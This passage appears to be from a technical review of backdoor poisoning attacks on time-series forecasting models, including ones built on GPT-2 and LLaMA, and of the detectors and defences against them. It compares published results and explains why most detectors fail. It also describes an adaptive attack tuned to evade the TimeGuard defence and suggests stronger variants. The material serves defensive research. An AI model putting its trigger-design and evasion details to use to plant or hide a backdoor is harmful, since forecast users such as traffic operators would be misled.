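The studies use two detectors, USAD and GDN, which both learn from data assumed to be normal. USAD learns to compress and reconstruct windows of readings. It reconstructs unfamiliar windows poorly, so a large error suggests an anomaly. GDN learns a graph of related variables and predicts each variable's next reading from its neighbours' recent readings. Its anomaly score depends on how far the real reading is from that prediction.

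The usual measure of a detector's success is the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned item gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. An AUC below 0.5 means that the detector tends to rate the poisoned data as more normal than the clean data.

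A detector with a high AUC can still be impractical. On five-minute traffic data, a detector that wrongly flags 5% of clean steps produces about 14 false alarms a day. Xiang and colleagues therefore also report the share of poisoned data each detector catches at that false-alarm rate. Random guessing would catch 5%.

### Conflicting results for BackTime

Lin and colleagues report AUCs between 0.498 and 0.539 for USAD on their five datasets, and between 0.527 and 0.645 for GDN. They conclude that detection is close to random guessing, which is fair for USAD but understates GDN's highest score, apparently on Weather. GDN did better than USAD on every dataset. One possible reason is that USAD adds up the errors over all variables, while GDN uses the largest deviation of any single variable, so clean variables dilute GDN's score less.

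The F1 score combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of poisoned steps found. USAD's F1 was zero on four datasets, so it found no poisoned steps at the chosen threshold. GDN's was about 0.50 on four datasets, but that may not reflect any skill. A detector that flags every step would also score 0.50 if a third of the steps were poisoned, the most that BackTime's settings allow.

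Xiang and colleagues found BackTime easier to detect on some datasets. They also ran a control in which they shifted the readings at BadTime's trigger positions by three standard deviations, to check that the detectors could find obvious tampering. The table gives AUCs, averaged over six forecasting models for the two attacks:

| Dataset | USAD, BackTime | USAD, BadTime | USAD, control | GDN, BackTime | GDN, BadTime | GDN, control |
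|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 0.638 | 0.505 | 0.884 | 0.597 | 0.502 | 0.976 |
| ETTh2 | 0.701 | 0.482 | 0.941 | 0.801 | 0.543 | 0.999 |
| ETTm1 | 0.630 | 0.581 | 0.762 | 0.643 | 0.509 | 0.742 |
| ETTm2 | 0.434 | 0.440 | 0.921 | 0.641 | 0.632 | 1.000 |
| Weather | 0.541 | 0.539 | 0.633 | 0.577 | 0.555 | 0.909 |
| Exchange | 0.456 | 0.487 | 0.835 | 0.585 | 0.514 | 0.940 |

Detectors reach AUCs of about 0.60 to 0.80 against BackTime on ETTh1, ETTh2 and ETTm1, but even the highest-scoring one would be of little use to an operator. On ETTh2, GDN reached an AUC of 0.801 yet caught only 5.8% of the poisoned data at a 5% false-alarm rate. The highest average detection rate against BackTime was 12.7%, by GDN on ETTm1.

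In the TDBA study, Liu and colleagues used only USAD, on three traffic datasets:

| Attack | PEMS03 | PEMS04 | PEMS08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BackTime | 0.528 | 0.575 | 0.539 |
| TDBA-Inv | 0.528 | 0.495 | 0.516 |
| TDBA-GCN | 0.531 | 0.496 | 0.498 |

These results seem to support the original finding that BackTime is hard to detect, but they may not be independent of it. The BackTime figures for PEMS03 and PEMS08 are 0.5279 and 0.5389. Both numbers also appear among the USAD results of Lin and colleagues, apparently for ETTm1 and Weather. Two matches to four decimals are unlikely to be a coincidence, so the comparison may reuse old figures instead of reporting new measurements.

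### What each test inspected

The studies differ in almost every part of the test:

| Test | Data inspected | Detector's training data | Datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, BackTime | Poisoned training set | Clean test set | PEMS03, PEMS04, PEMS08, Weather, ETTm1 |
| Liu and colleagues, BackTime and TDBA | Poisoned training set | Clean test set | PEMS03, PEMS04, PEMS08 |
| Xiang and colleagues, BackTime | Test series containing triggers and patterns | Earlier clean data | Four ETT datasets, Weather, Exchange |
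| Xiang and colleagues, BadTime | Inputs containing only the trigger | Earlier clean data | Four ETT datasets, Weather, Exchange |

Much of the apparent conflict comes from the choice of datasets. BackTime's highest AUC in the BadTime study was on ETTh2, which Lin and colleagues did not test. The two studies share only Weather and ETTm1. On Weather, they nearly agree for USAD (0.539 and 0.541), and GDN's AUC is lower in the later study. They disagree mainly on ETTm1, where the AUCs for USAD and GDN appear to be 0.528 and 0.537 in the original study and are 0.630 and 0.643 in the BadTime study.

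The length of the false pattern could explain much of that gap. The original seven-step pattern lasts an hour and three quarters on ETTm1. The 52-step pattern that Xiang and colleagues gave BackTime lasts 13 hours and seems to be much larger, so there is far more of it to detect. However, they attacked only one of the seven variables, compared with two or three in the original study, which should have made detection harder.

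The detector's training data probably affects the results too. In the original study, the detector learned from the last fifth of ETTm1, about five months, and then scored the first 14 months. Clean readings from seasons missing from its training data could look anomalous, which would push the AUC towards 0.5. In the BadTime study, the detector could learn from up to 16 months of data and scored only the next four.

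These differences could explain the whole gap on ETTm1, but nobody has changed them one at a time. A useful test would be to run the BadTime study's detectors on BackTime's original seven-step patterns.

Another problem with the TDBA test is that Liu and colleagues describe only the timestamps with triggers as anomalies. If they labelled the data this way, the false pattern counts as clean, and flagging it lowers a detector's AUC. Suppose a detector gave every pattern step a high score but couldn't tell trigger steps from real readings. If the injections didn't overlap, its AUC would be about 0.38, even though it had found seven of every 11 false steps. Detectors with published AUCs near 0.5 may therefore have found some of the poisoned data.

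It is also unclear where a victim of BackTime or TDBA would get clean data to train a detector. A detector trained on the victim's own poisoned data could learn to treat the false readings as normal. BadTime's victim doesn't have this problem, because it still has its original data.

### How well BadTime's trigger hides

The best evidence for BadTime's stealth comes from ETTh1 and ETTh2, where the detectors' AUCs were between 0.88 and 1.00 on the control but between 0.48 and 0.54 on BadTime's trigger. The result for USAD on Weather is much weaker evidence, because USAD often missed even the control's shift of three standard deviations (AUC 0.633) and so might well miss a subtler trigger. The other two attack studies report no control, so their AUCs near 0.5 could reflect either a well-hidden attack or a poor detector.

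On ETTm2, GDN's AUC for BadTime was 0.632, nearly the same as for BackTime. Xiang and colleagues point out that GDN flagged no more triggered windows than clean ones at the 5% false-alarm rate. This is weak evidence that the trigger is hard to detect, because at the same rate GDN caught only 4.4% of the shifted data in the Exchange control, even though its AUC there was 0.940.

BadTime's lower AUCs also don't show that its trigger is better hidden than BackTime's. The BackTime series contained both triggers and target patterns, while the BadTime inputs contained only triggers. Xiang and colleagues tested the data each attack's victim would see, which is a reasonable way to compare the overall risk of exposure. But BadTime's attacker avoids exposing the target pattern by controlling the training, whatever the trigger looks like. Comparing the triggers alone would require running the detectors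 on BackTime's triggered inputs without the target patterns.

BadTime also argues that spreading the trigger over several variables makes it harder to notice. In its runs on ETTh1, GDN's AUC was 0.505 with one poisoned variable, 0.502 with two, 0.609 with three, 0.573 with four and 0.555 with five. The differences are small and give no sign that spreading a trigger of fixed total length hides it from GDN.

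### Detectors built to catch triggers

USAD and GDN inspect only the data. Other detectors also use the suspect model and test how its prediction responds to changes. Nguyen and colleagues adapted three of these from classification:

- STRIP mixes the input with other inputs many times and flags it if the prediction barely changes, because a strong trigger can keep forcing the same output.
- TeCo corrupts the input in several ways and flags it if the prediction withstands some kinds of corruption much better than others.
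- IBD-PSC enlarges some of the model's internal parameters and flags the input if the prediction stays unusually stable.

Because forecasts have no labels, Nguyen and colleagues replaced the criteria based on accuracy with ones based on MAE. They also replaced the changes made to images with ones suited to time series, and otherwise kept the original procedures. They tested the detectors on BackTime and on a fixed random trigger. The table gives AUCs averaged over three forecasting models, and the time needed to process 200 samples:

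| Dataset | Detector | AUC, random trigger | AUC, BackTime | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEMS03 | STRIP | 0.518 | 0.501 | 278.3 |
| | TeCo | 0.563 | 0.478 | 38.4 |
| | IBD-PSC | 0.364 | 0.486 | 9.9 |
| Weather | STRIP | 0.300 | 0.497 | 198.5 |
| | TeCo | 0.581 | 0.547 | 25.4 |
| | IBD-PSC | 0.317 | 0.390 | 9.8 |
| ETTm1 | STRIP | 0.490 | 0.477 | 205.5 |
| | TeCo | 0.614 | 0.524 | 25.4 |
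| | IBD-PSC | 0.378 | 0.486 | 9.7 |

None of the three detectors is reliable. TeCo has the highest average AUC, at 0.551, and it mostly misses even a random trigger that never changes. The F1 scores are no better, ranging from 0.506 to 0.591. Flagging every sample would give an F1 of 0.667 if half the samples contained a trigger, as the study's baseline of 0.500 implies.

IBD-PSC assumes that triggered forecasts are more stable than clean ones when the model's parameters change. Its AUC is below 0.5 in all six tests, which suggests that triggered forecasts are in fact less stable. Reversing the rule would give an average AUC of 0.60, which is higher than TeCo's but still poor. A defender would also need to confirm that the reversal holds on other attacks.

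Nguyen and colleagues attribute the failures partly to the use of a single score for the whole input, which mixes the poisoned variables with the clean majority. Scoring each variable separately might help, but they did not test this for these three detectors.

They also consider the detectors too slow for real-time use. Without a detector, 200 forecasts take about 2.5 seconds. STRIP is roughly 100 times slower, taking 1.4 seconds per forecast on PEMS03. New PEMS03 readings arrive only every five minutes, so for a single traffic model, the low accuracy is a much bigger problem than the delay.

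### Why a missed anomaly doesn't prove stealth

USAD and GDN compare readings with what is normal for the series, so each false stretch could pass even though the poisoned dataset as a whole contains an obvious repeated pattern. Because BackTime reuses one target pattern, the same six step-to-step changes can recur up to 472 times on each target sensor in PEMS03. Real counts on a busy road would rarely repeat such a sequence exactly, so a simple search for repeats might expose the attack. None of the attack papers reports trying this. An attacker could respond by adding noise to each copy, though that might make the attack less accurate.

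Evidence from Nguyen and colleagues suggests that a more specific test can work. On the Weather dataset, they found that windows poisoned by BackTime were unusually similar to their nearest neighbours, but only on the poisoned variables. They use this similarity to filter training data. USAD's AUC for detecting BackTime on the same dataset was only about 0.54.

The victim of a BadTime attack never receives the poisoned training windows, so it can't search them for repeats. But the attacker writes the same 28 trigger values into the live readings in every attack, so a search of stored inputs could find the copies after the second use, although too late to stop the first false forecast.

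## Training a safe model on poisoned data and repairing a poisoned one

A victim who can't find the false readings can still try to train a model that doesn't learn from them, or repair the model afterwards. Nguyen and colleagues adapted ten such defences from classification and tested them on forecasting models. They then designed their own defence, TimeGuard, for a victim who controls the training but has no data known to be clean.

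### Ten defences designed for classifiers

The ten defences act at different points:

- Before training, Spectral, TED and TED++ delete suspicious windows. Spectral looks for outliers in a model's internal features, and the other two follow how a window's nearest neighbours change from layer to layer.
- During training, ABL and ESTI use the training loss to single out suspicious windows and limit what the model learns from them. PDB plants a harmless backdoor of the defender's own, meant to override the attacker's.
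- After training, fine-tuning continues training on clean data. Fine-pruning first removes units that clean inputs rarely activate. NAD fine-tunes one copy of the model and uses it to teach another. IMS searches for trigger-like input changes and learns which parts of the model to switch off.

The three filters normally compare examples within a class. Forecasts have no classes, so Nguyen and colleagues grouped similar windows with a clustering algorithm instead. The table shows results against BackTime on PEMS03, averaged over FEDformer, SimpleTM and TimesNet:

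| Defence | Needs clean data | Clean error | Attack error | FDER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 17.607 | 14.201 | – |
| Spectral | No | 18.666 | 15.245 | 0.539 |
| TED | Yes | 18.606 | 13.953 | 0.495 |
| TED++ | Yes | 18.565 | 14.541 | 0.513 |
| ABL | No | 18.761 | 14.481 | 0.509 |
| ESTI | Yes | 19.219 | 15.897 | 0.532 |
| PDB | Yes | 18.967 | 22.397 | 0.639 |
| Fine-tuning | Yes | 18.934 | 18.196 | 0.594 |
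| Fine-pruning | Yes | 18.686 | 19.736 | 0.623 |
| NAD | Yes | 18.584 | 18.158 | 0.600 |
| IMS | Yes | 18.418 | 14.351 | 0.509 |
| TimeGuard | No | 18.048 | 39.303 | 0.808 |

An FDER of 0.5 means no net benefit. For TimeGuard, the averages in the table give

$$\text{FDER}=\tfrac12\left[\left(1-\frac{14.201}{39.303}\right)-\left(1-\frac{17.607}{18.048}\right)+1\right]=\tfrac12\,(0.639-0.024+1)=0.807$$

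The published 0.808 is the mean of three scores, one per forecasting model. The same calculation gives 0.575 for fine-tuning and 0.647 for PDB, close to their published scores. Fine-tuning raises the attack error by 28% and PDB raises it by 58%, while TimeGuard nearly triples it.

The clean errors are less reliable because the main results probably compare the repaired models with a different set of undefended models. In those results, all ten borrowed defences appear to raise TimesNet's clean error by at least 12%, from 19.46 to 21.84 or more. But in a later experiment, which seems to use the same setting, Nguyen and colleagues report a clean error of 22.04 for an undefended TimesNet. The IMS results almost exactly match that experiment's undefended results on all three models, so IMS probably changed nothing, and the repair methods probably started from this second set of models. If so,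 fine-tuning raised TimesNet's clean error by about 4%, rather than the 18% implied by the main results.

### Why most of them fail

Spectral, TED and TED++ score each window as a whole, but BackTime falsifies only 30% of the variables. In a poisoned PEMS03 window, about 250 of the 358 sensors have genuine readings, and these dominate any overall score. IMS has a similar problem because it searches for a trigger across all variables, which spreads the reconstructed trigger over sensors that never carried one. Nguyen and colleagues call this signal dilution. Deleting whole windows also discards genuine data, because most variables in each are untouched.

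ABL and ESTI fail for another reason. Both depend on the loss on poisoned examples behaving differently from the loss on clean ones early in training, as it often does when a trigger gives a classifier a shortcut to one label. With FEDformer on Weather, the two losses converged within the first few epochs. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that predicting continuous values lets the model fit poisoned windows about as closely as clean ones. Overlapping windows make the losses even harder to tell apart, because windows that contain only part of the trigger or pattern are hard to predict.

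All the defences that work, even partly, use clean data. PDB also assumes that the defender knows the length of the attacker's trigger, which Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. It adds a fixed marker to every live input, and they made the marker as long as the trigger. PDB does much worse when the defender doesn't know that length, possibly because a marker in the right place also erases the trigger.

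### How TimeGuard decides what to learn from

TimeGuard judges each variable in each window separately. Let $m_{t,c}$ be 1 if the defender currently trusts variable $c$ in the window at time $t$, and 0 otherwise. The model then minimises

$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{\sum_{t,c}m_{t,c}}\sum_{t,c}m_{t,c}\,\ell\big(f^{(c)}_\theta(X_{t,h}),\,x^{(c)}_{t,f}\big)$$

where $X_{t,h}$ is the full input window, $x^{(c)}_{t,f}$ is the future of variable $c$, and $f^{(c)}_\theta$ is the model's forecast for it. The model still reads every variable's past, including any triggers. The mask only stops it from learning to predict the untrusted futures. If one road's readings contain a trigger and a false jam, the defender can ignore that road's future and still use the genuine futures of the other roads in the same window.

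The defender starts with a small trusted pool for each variable, using two criteria.

The first is *reverse consistency*. The defender trains a second model for ten epochs to reconstruct the past from the future, with both reversed in time, then selects the 20% of windows with the lowest reconstruction error for each variable. Poisoned windows should be harder to reconstruct because the attacker designs the trigger to predict the pattern, not the reverse. This reasoning suits BackTime, where different triggers can precede the same pattern. It is less convincing for a fixed trigger, because the reverse model could learn that the same trigger always precedes the pattern.

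The other criterion is *neighbourhood distance*, which exploits the attacker's reuse of similar triggers and patterns. The distance between two windows of the same variable is

$$d(x_i,x_j)=1-r_\omega(x_i,x_j),\qquad \omega_\tau=\exp\!\left(-\frac{(\tau-t_{IN})^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $r_\omega$ is a Pearson correlation in which step $\tau$ has weight $\omega_\tau$, and $\sigma$ is 2. Correlation ignores level and scale, so two copies of a false jam look alike even if one starts at 20 vehicles and the other at 200. TimeGuard averages each window's distance to its 20 or 32 nearest neighbours and selects the 20% of windows with the largest average.

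The weights are largest near the boundary between past and future. A step two places from the centre has a weight of 0.61, and one six places away has 0.01. In a window where BackTime's trigger comes right before the forecast, over 95% of the weight falls on the 11 false steps. The measure therefore suits BackTime very well, but probably suits TDBA less. If TDBA delays its pattern by five steps, the pattern has only about 1% of the weight in the corresponding window. In later windows, the pattern is closer to the boundary but the trigger is farther from it. Nguyen and colleagues did not test TimeGuard on TDBA.

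The initial pool contains only the windows that meet both criteria. If the criteria were unrelated, the pool would hold 4% of each variable's windows, or about 630 on PEMS03. The real number may be smaller because the criteria partly conflict. Unusual windows have distant neighbours but are also hard to reconstruct.

The model trains on this pool for ten epochs. Over the next 90, the pool's size rises steadily from 20% to 50% of each variable's windows, and the defender chooses its members again in every epoch:

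1. Measure each window's distance from its neighbours outside the trusted pool, where poisoned windows should accumulate.
2. Take the windows with the largest distances as candidates. Their number is the intended pool size multiplied by a factor $\pi$, set to 1.25 or 1.5.
3. Admit the candidates with the lowest forecasting loss until the pool is full.

Suppose the pool should contain 40% of the windows and $\pi$ is 1.5. The 60% of windows with the largest distances become candidates, and the two thirds of them with the lowest loss enter the pool. The 40% with the smallest distances can't enter, however low their loss is. To save time, the defender finds each window's nearest neighbours once and reuses the list.

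At the end of training, this rule excludes the most similar 25% of windows if $\pi$ is 1.5, or 37.5% if it is 1.25. Windows with BackTime's whole trigger followed by at least part of the pattern make up at most 21% of a targeted sensor's windows on PEMS03. The rule can therefore exclude nearly all of them if the distance measure ranks them correctly.

### Which parts of TimeGuard matter

Nguyen and colleagues removed parts of TimeGuard one at a time on PEMS03:

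| Version | FDER, random trigger | Clean error, BackTime | Attack error, BackTime | FDER, BackTime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full TimeGuard | 0.868 | 18.048 | 39.303 | 0.808 |
| Judges whole windows | 0.478 | 19.068 | 14.925 | 0.507 |
| No distance criterion at the start | 0.853 | 18.418 | 38.349 | 0.795 |
| No reverse consistency at the start | 0.865 | 18.608 | 39.612 | 0.796 |
| Neither starting criterion | 0.852 | 18.273 | 38.560 | 0.799 |
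| Pool grows by loss alone | 0.607 | 20.081 | 22.918 | 0.586 |

Judging each variable separately is essential. When TimeGuard judges whole windows, it gives no protection, which strongly supports the dilution explanation.

Using distance as the pool grows also matters, but the benefit depends on the forecasting model. Using loss alone raised the attack error on SimpleTM from 9.13 with no defence to 31.92, but on FEDformer the error was 9.51, lower than with no defence. Training loss can therefore still help separate poisoned from clean data on some models, as long as the defender measures it for each variable. The published example of converging losses comes from FEDformer, the model on which selection by loss does worst.

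The starting criteria contribute little. Removing both lowers the FDER against BackTime by only 0.009, a smaller drop than removing either one alone. These differences are too small to support Nguyen and colleagues' claim that the criteria are critical, especially since two sets of undefended models differ by more. A defender could probably skip the reverse model and lose very little.

The final pool size matters mainly when it is large. Raising it from 50% to 80% lowered the attack error from 39.28 to 35.10. At 80%, with $\pi$ at either 1.25 or 1.5, every window is a candidate by the end of training, so the distance filter no longer has any effect. This probably explains the drop.

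Nguyen and colleagues also tried measuring distance with features from TS2Vec, a separate neural network, instead of the raw readings. On the Weather dataset, this lowered the FDER from 0.874 to 0.833, and training TS2Vec took about 22 hours.

### Other datasets and the cost of training

TimeGuard's lead over PDB, the best of the borrowed defences on PEMS03, varies a lot between datasets. The table shows results against BackTime:

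| Dataset | Clean error, undefended | Clean error, TimeGuard | Attack error, undefended | Attack error, PDB | Attack error, TimeGuard | FDER, PDB | FDER, TimeGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEMS03 | 17.607 | 18.048 | 14.201 | 22.397 | 39.303 | 0.639 | 0.808 |
| Weather | 10.768 | 10.716 | 15.913 | 56.439 | 66.534 | 0.827 | 0.874 |
| ETTm1 | 1.114 | 1.268 | 0.805 | 1.422 | 1.443 | 0.648 | 0.652 |
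| GBA | 30.640 | 33.328 | 35.036 | 46.280 | 67.650 | 0.622 | 0.698 |
| Exchange | 0.0159 | 0.0177 | 0.0498 | 0.1161 | 0.1191 | 0.667 | 0.777 |

GBA is a traffic dataset with 2,352 sensors. On ETTm1, TimeGuard barely beats PDB and raises the clean error by 14%, well above the 5% limit given in the paper's abstract. Performing about as well as PDB is still useful, because TimeGuard needs neither clean data nor the trigger's length.

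TimeGuard is not the best choice in every case, despite its averages. With FEDformer, plain fine-tuning beats it on Weather (0.942 against 0.883) and ETTm1 (0.687 against 0.582). With SimpleTM on GBA, TimeGuard raises the clean error by 22% and has a lower FDER than PDB.

TimeGuard also works when the attacker poisons every variable, although it was designed for attacks on only some of them. On PEMS03, its FDER in that case was 0.748, compared with 0.690 for PDB.

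Even without a defence, BackTime became less effective when Nguyen and colleagues extended the PEMS03 forecast from 12 to 48 steps, with its attack error rising above 30 on all three models. They kept BackTime's usual share of target variables, so its weakness on long forecasts in the BadTime study probably isn't due only to having a single target. The TimeGuard defence also became slightly less effective at 36 and 48 steps on FEDformer and SimpleTM, perhaps because averaging the loss over more steps makes poisoned windows harder to distinguish from clean ones.

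On PEMS03, training with TimeGuard takes 56 minutes on average, 1.58 times as long as ordinary training. PDB takes 51 minutes and ESTI takes two and a half hours. On GBA, TimeGuard takes over six hours, about 3.5 times as long as ordinary training. After training, forecasts take no longer than usual, whereas detectors that test each live input slow them down.

A defender who doesn't know whether the data is poisoned also needs to know how much TimeGuard increases forecast error when there is no attack. On unpoisoned PEMS03 data, it raised the average clean error by 1.8%, compared with 8.1% for PDB. Nguyen and colleagues' figures for FEDformer show a 6.5% increase, from 15.680 to 16.695, although they state that the increase is no more than 3.5% on any model.

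### An attack designed to evade TimeGuard

An attacker who knows about TimeGuard could try to make poisoned windows meet its criteria. Nguyen and colleagues built such an attack by adding two terms to the loss of BackTime's trigger generator. One term favors triggers that a reverse model can reconstruct from the target pattern, and the other penalizes poisoned windows that resemble earlier ones.

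The new attack was slightly weaker than the original against undefended models, with an attack error of 15.343 instead of 14.201. It was stronger against TimeGuard, lowering the attack error from 39.303 to 30.575 and the FDER from 0.808 to 0.744. TimeGuard still helped, keeping the attack error about twice as high as in undefended models. SimpleTM was affected most, with its attack error falling from 36.63 to 22.39.

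A stronger attack seems possible than this one, which Nguyen and colleagues describe as a worst case. Their attacker varies only the triggers and always writes the same target pattern, whose first steps count heavily in TimeGuard's distance measure. An attacker could also vary the pattern slightly each time or delay it. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a trigger and pattern resembling common behaviour, such as a nearly straight rise, would be hard to separate from clean data. A strict filter would then remove many genuine windows, and a lenient one would leave the backdoor in place.

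### Repairing a model with clean data

If the model is already poisoned, the simplest repair is to fine-tune it on data that the victim trusts. Nguyen and colleagues did this with 5% of the training windows. The results against BackTime depend heavily on the forecasting model:

| Dataset | Model | Attack error before | Attack error after fine-tuning | Attack error after fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
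| PEMS03 | FEDformer | 10.76 | 17.77 | 21.45 |
| | SimpleTM | 9.13 | 13.29 | 13.95 |
| | TimesNet | 22.71 | 23.53 | 23.81 |
| Weather | FEDformer | 8.02 | 69.54 | 58.00 |
| | SimpleTM | 15.30 | 17.03 | 19.54 |
| | TimesNet | 24.42 | 66.80 | 67.48 |
| ETTm1 | FEDformer | 0.91 | 1.70 | 1.66 |
| | SimpleTM | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| | TimesNet | 1.00 | 1.48 | 1.42 |

On Weather, fine-tuning increases FEDformer's attack error almost ninefold but hardly changes SimpleTM's. A victim can't tell which result they got without knowing the trigger, because the clean error looks acceptable in both cases.

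Pruning a model before fine-tuning it adds little protection. To fine-prune a model, the defender ranks its units by their average activity on clean inputs and removes the least active in rounds, stopping when the validation error rises too much. This assumes that the backdoor depends on units that ordinary inputs rarely activate. In the nine cases above, fine-pruning gives a higher attack error than fine-tuning in six and a lower one in three, usually by a small margin. Either the backdoor shares most of its units with ordinary forecasting, or the pruning stops before reaching the units the backdoor depends on.

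Removing BadTime's backdoor seems to need much more clean data. Of the defences Xiang and colleagues tested, only fine-tuning on half of the training data removed it almost entirely. The victim still has its original data, so the obstacle is computing power. A victim with enough of it to fine-tune on half the data for many epochs may also be able to train its own model and avoid the outside platform.

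TimeGuard can't help this victim directly, because the attacker runs the training. Nguyen and colleagues tested it on BadTime, but they wrote a finished BadTime trigger into PEMS03 and let the defender train the model. The attack error rose from 20.9 to 38.1 with TimeGuard and to 37.9 with PDB, so the two were almost equally effective.

The published scores show a much larger difference, 0.847 for TimeGuard and 0.715 for PDB, but this is almost certainly a mistake. TimeGuard's scores for the three models in this test (0.867, 0.918 and 0.756) are identical to its scores against a different attack, FreqBack-TSF, and don't match the errors printed beside them. Recalculating from those errors gives TimeGuard an average of about 0.73. TimeGuard has a lower clean error than PDB (19.3 against 21.7), but reducing clean error below that of the undefended model doesn't raise FDER.

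### Whether the forecast returns to the truth

A high attack error after a defence shows that the forecast no longer follows the attacker's pattern, but not that the forecast is accurate. If the true flow is 200 vehicles and the attacker wants a forecast of 240, forecasts of 200 and 280 have the same attack error.

The defense can be checked by comparing the defended model with one trained on clean data. In the original BackTime study, clean models had an average error of 35.62 against the cone-shaped pattern on PEMS03. TimeGuard's 39.30 is close to that, as expected if the forecasts had returned to normal. TimeGuard's error was 66.53 on Weather, compared with 94.43 for the clean models, and 1.44 on ETTm1, compared with 2.58. By this measure, it undid about 64% of BackTime's effect on Weather and 36% on ETTm1. These figures are rough because the two studies used different sets of forecasting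 models.

The results for random triggers on PEMS03 are more worrying, even though the forecasts are further from the attacker's pattern. With TimeGuard, this distance (the attack error) is 104.7 on average and 100.4 for FEDformer. In the BackTime study, the forecasts of a FEDformer trained on clean data were 39.86 from the pattern and 15.78 from the truth, so the pattern can't have been more than about 56 from the truth on average. If the same holds in the TimeGuard experiment, the defended FEDformer's forecasts were at least 44 from the truth when the trigger was present, more than two and a half times its clean error of 16.6. The attacker could therefore still make the forecasts much less accurate, even without controlling their shape.

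The defended FEDformer's FDER was 0.92 because its distance was much greater than the honest model's 39.86. At the honest model's distance, it would have scored 0.80.

Some of the remaining error may not reflect a failure of the defence, because the trigger overwrites the four most recent readings and even a model trained on clean data might forecast badly from that input. Nguyen and colleagues show examples with FEDformer on PEMS03 in which TimeGuard partly recovers the true trend after a BackTime trigger, but they don't report the average error against the true values for triggered inputs. Measuring that error for both the defended model and one trained on clean data would show how much of the damage remains after the defence.

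## Backdoors in pretrained forecasting models

BackTime, BadTime and TDBA all attack a victim who trains a forecaster on its own series or pays someone else to do so. A developer trains a pretrained forecasting model once on a large collection of data, and many users then apply it to their own data with little or no further training. A backdoor in such a model could reach all of them. As of 4 December 2026, no published paper seems to report planting one in a general pretrained forecaster. The nearest evidence comes from a language model adapted to traffic forecasting, a set of spacecraft forecasters and a pretrained classifier.

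### Two kinds of pretrained forecaster

General pretrained forecasters, often called time-series foundation models, include Time-MoE, Google's TimesFM, Amazon's Chronos and Salesforce's Moirai. According to *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, developers train them on large collections of time series from many fields so that they can forecast *zero-shot*, meaning on a new series without further training. The model's parameters then stay fixed during use.

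Language-model forecasters start from a model trained on text, such as GPT-2. Time-LLM and AutoTimes convert segments of a time series into a form the language model can process, then convert its output back into numbers. Both normally leave the language model's weights unchanged and train only the small conversion layers. The user therefore needs training data for the series, which an attacker could poison.

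*Mind the Intention* excludes language-model forecasters from its study of power networks, partly on the grounds that ordinary Transformers are more practical targets for a controllable backdoor. The only published test on a language-model forecaster does not support that view.

### Three places to plant a backdoor

An attacker could poison the pretraining data, the published checkpoint (the file of weights that users download) or the data a user later trains the model on. In every case, the attacker must then insert the trigger into the user's live readings.

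| Entry point | What the attacker must control | What the backdoor must survive | Nearest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining collection | Some of the series the developer gathers | Dilution by all the other series, then any fine-tuning | None for forecasters |
| Published checkpoint | The weights users download | Fine-tuning, if the user does any | Small spacecraft models and a pretrained classifier |
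| Fine-tuning data | Some of the user's own training series | Nothing, unless the user retrains later | A language-model forecaster |

### Poisoned fine-tuning data

An attacker who poisons fine-tuning data is in the same position as BackTime's attacker, except that the victim's model is already pretrained. Nguyen and colleagues tested this case while evaluating their defence, TimeGuard, which leaves suspicious stretches of each variable out of training. They attacked AutoTimes, built in turn on GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-7B, by poisoning the PEMS03 dataset at BackTime's usual injection rates.

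| Language model | Clean error | Attack error, random trigger | Attack error, BackTime | Clean error, BackTime with TimeGuard | Attack error, BackTime with TimeGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 21.01 | 19.35 | 6.24 | 21.81 | 32.05 |
| OPT-1.3B | 20.92 | 22.95 | 6.16 | 21.20 | 33.93 |
| LLaMA-7B | 20.98 | – | 6.00 | 21.39 | 32.79 |

BackTime works unusually well on AutoTimes. The attack error is less than a third of the clean error, so the poisoned model forecasts the false pattern more accurately than real traffic. Nguyen and colleagues ran the same attack on six conventional forecasters, and only SOFTS, a model built from MLPs, had a lower attack error than AutoTimes (3.19). FEDformer's was 10.76 and TimesNet's was 22.71.

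Replacing GPT-2 with the much larger LLaMA-7B makes little difference, lowering the attack error by less than 4% and leaving the clean error almost unchanged. If Nguyen and colleagues kept the language model's weights fixed, as AutoTimes normally does, the backdoor must be in the small layers trained on PEMS03. The experiment would then show that adapting a clean language model can introduce a backdoor, but not that the language model itself can contain one.

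The choice of trigger matters much more for AutoTimes than for most other models. BackTime's attack error is 68% lower than that of random triggers with GPT-2 and 73% lower with OPT-1.3B, compared with an average of 20% lower for the three models in the main experiments. Nguyen and colleagues don't explain the difference. BackTime also computes its triggers from recent readings, so this comparison doesn't show whether a well-chosen fixed trigger would work on AutoTimes.

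TimeGuard raises BackTime's attack error with GPT-2 from 6.239 to 32.046, which is the source of the claim of at least a 5.14-fold increase on a language-model forecaster. The multiple is large mainly because the initial error is low. The final error is fairly close to the 35.62 measured between clean models' forecasts and the attack pattern in the original BackTime study. With LLaMA-7B, TimeGuard increases training time from 13.6 to 19.5 hours. PDB takes about as long but reaches an attack error of only 25.80.

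A random trigger can still ruin the defended models' forecasts, as it did with FEDformer. The triggered forecasts differ from the pattern by an average of 216 with GPT-2 and 221 with OPT-1.3B. If the pattern is as close to the truth as it was for FEDformer, the GPT-2 forecasts must differ from the truth by an average of at least 160, over seven times the clean error.

Each round of fine-tuning gives an attacker another chance to insert a backdoor. *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (Kotowski, Shendy and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about spacecraft, whose forecasting models need regular retraining as the mission and the space environment change. An attacker could falsify the telemetry at its source, in transit or on a server.

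### A checkpoint with a backdoor already inside

Kotowski and colleagues also provide the closest published example of a poisoned forecasting checkpoint. For a competition run by the European Space Agency (ESA), they trained one clean model on 14 years of telemetry from a real mission, then made 45 poisoned copies. More than 200 teams received the clean model, its training data and the poisoned copies, and tried to reconstruct each copy's trigger. The task imitates a security check on an updated model from a subcontractor, or any other source, when the auditor can't see the data behind the update.

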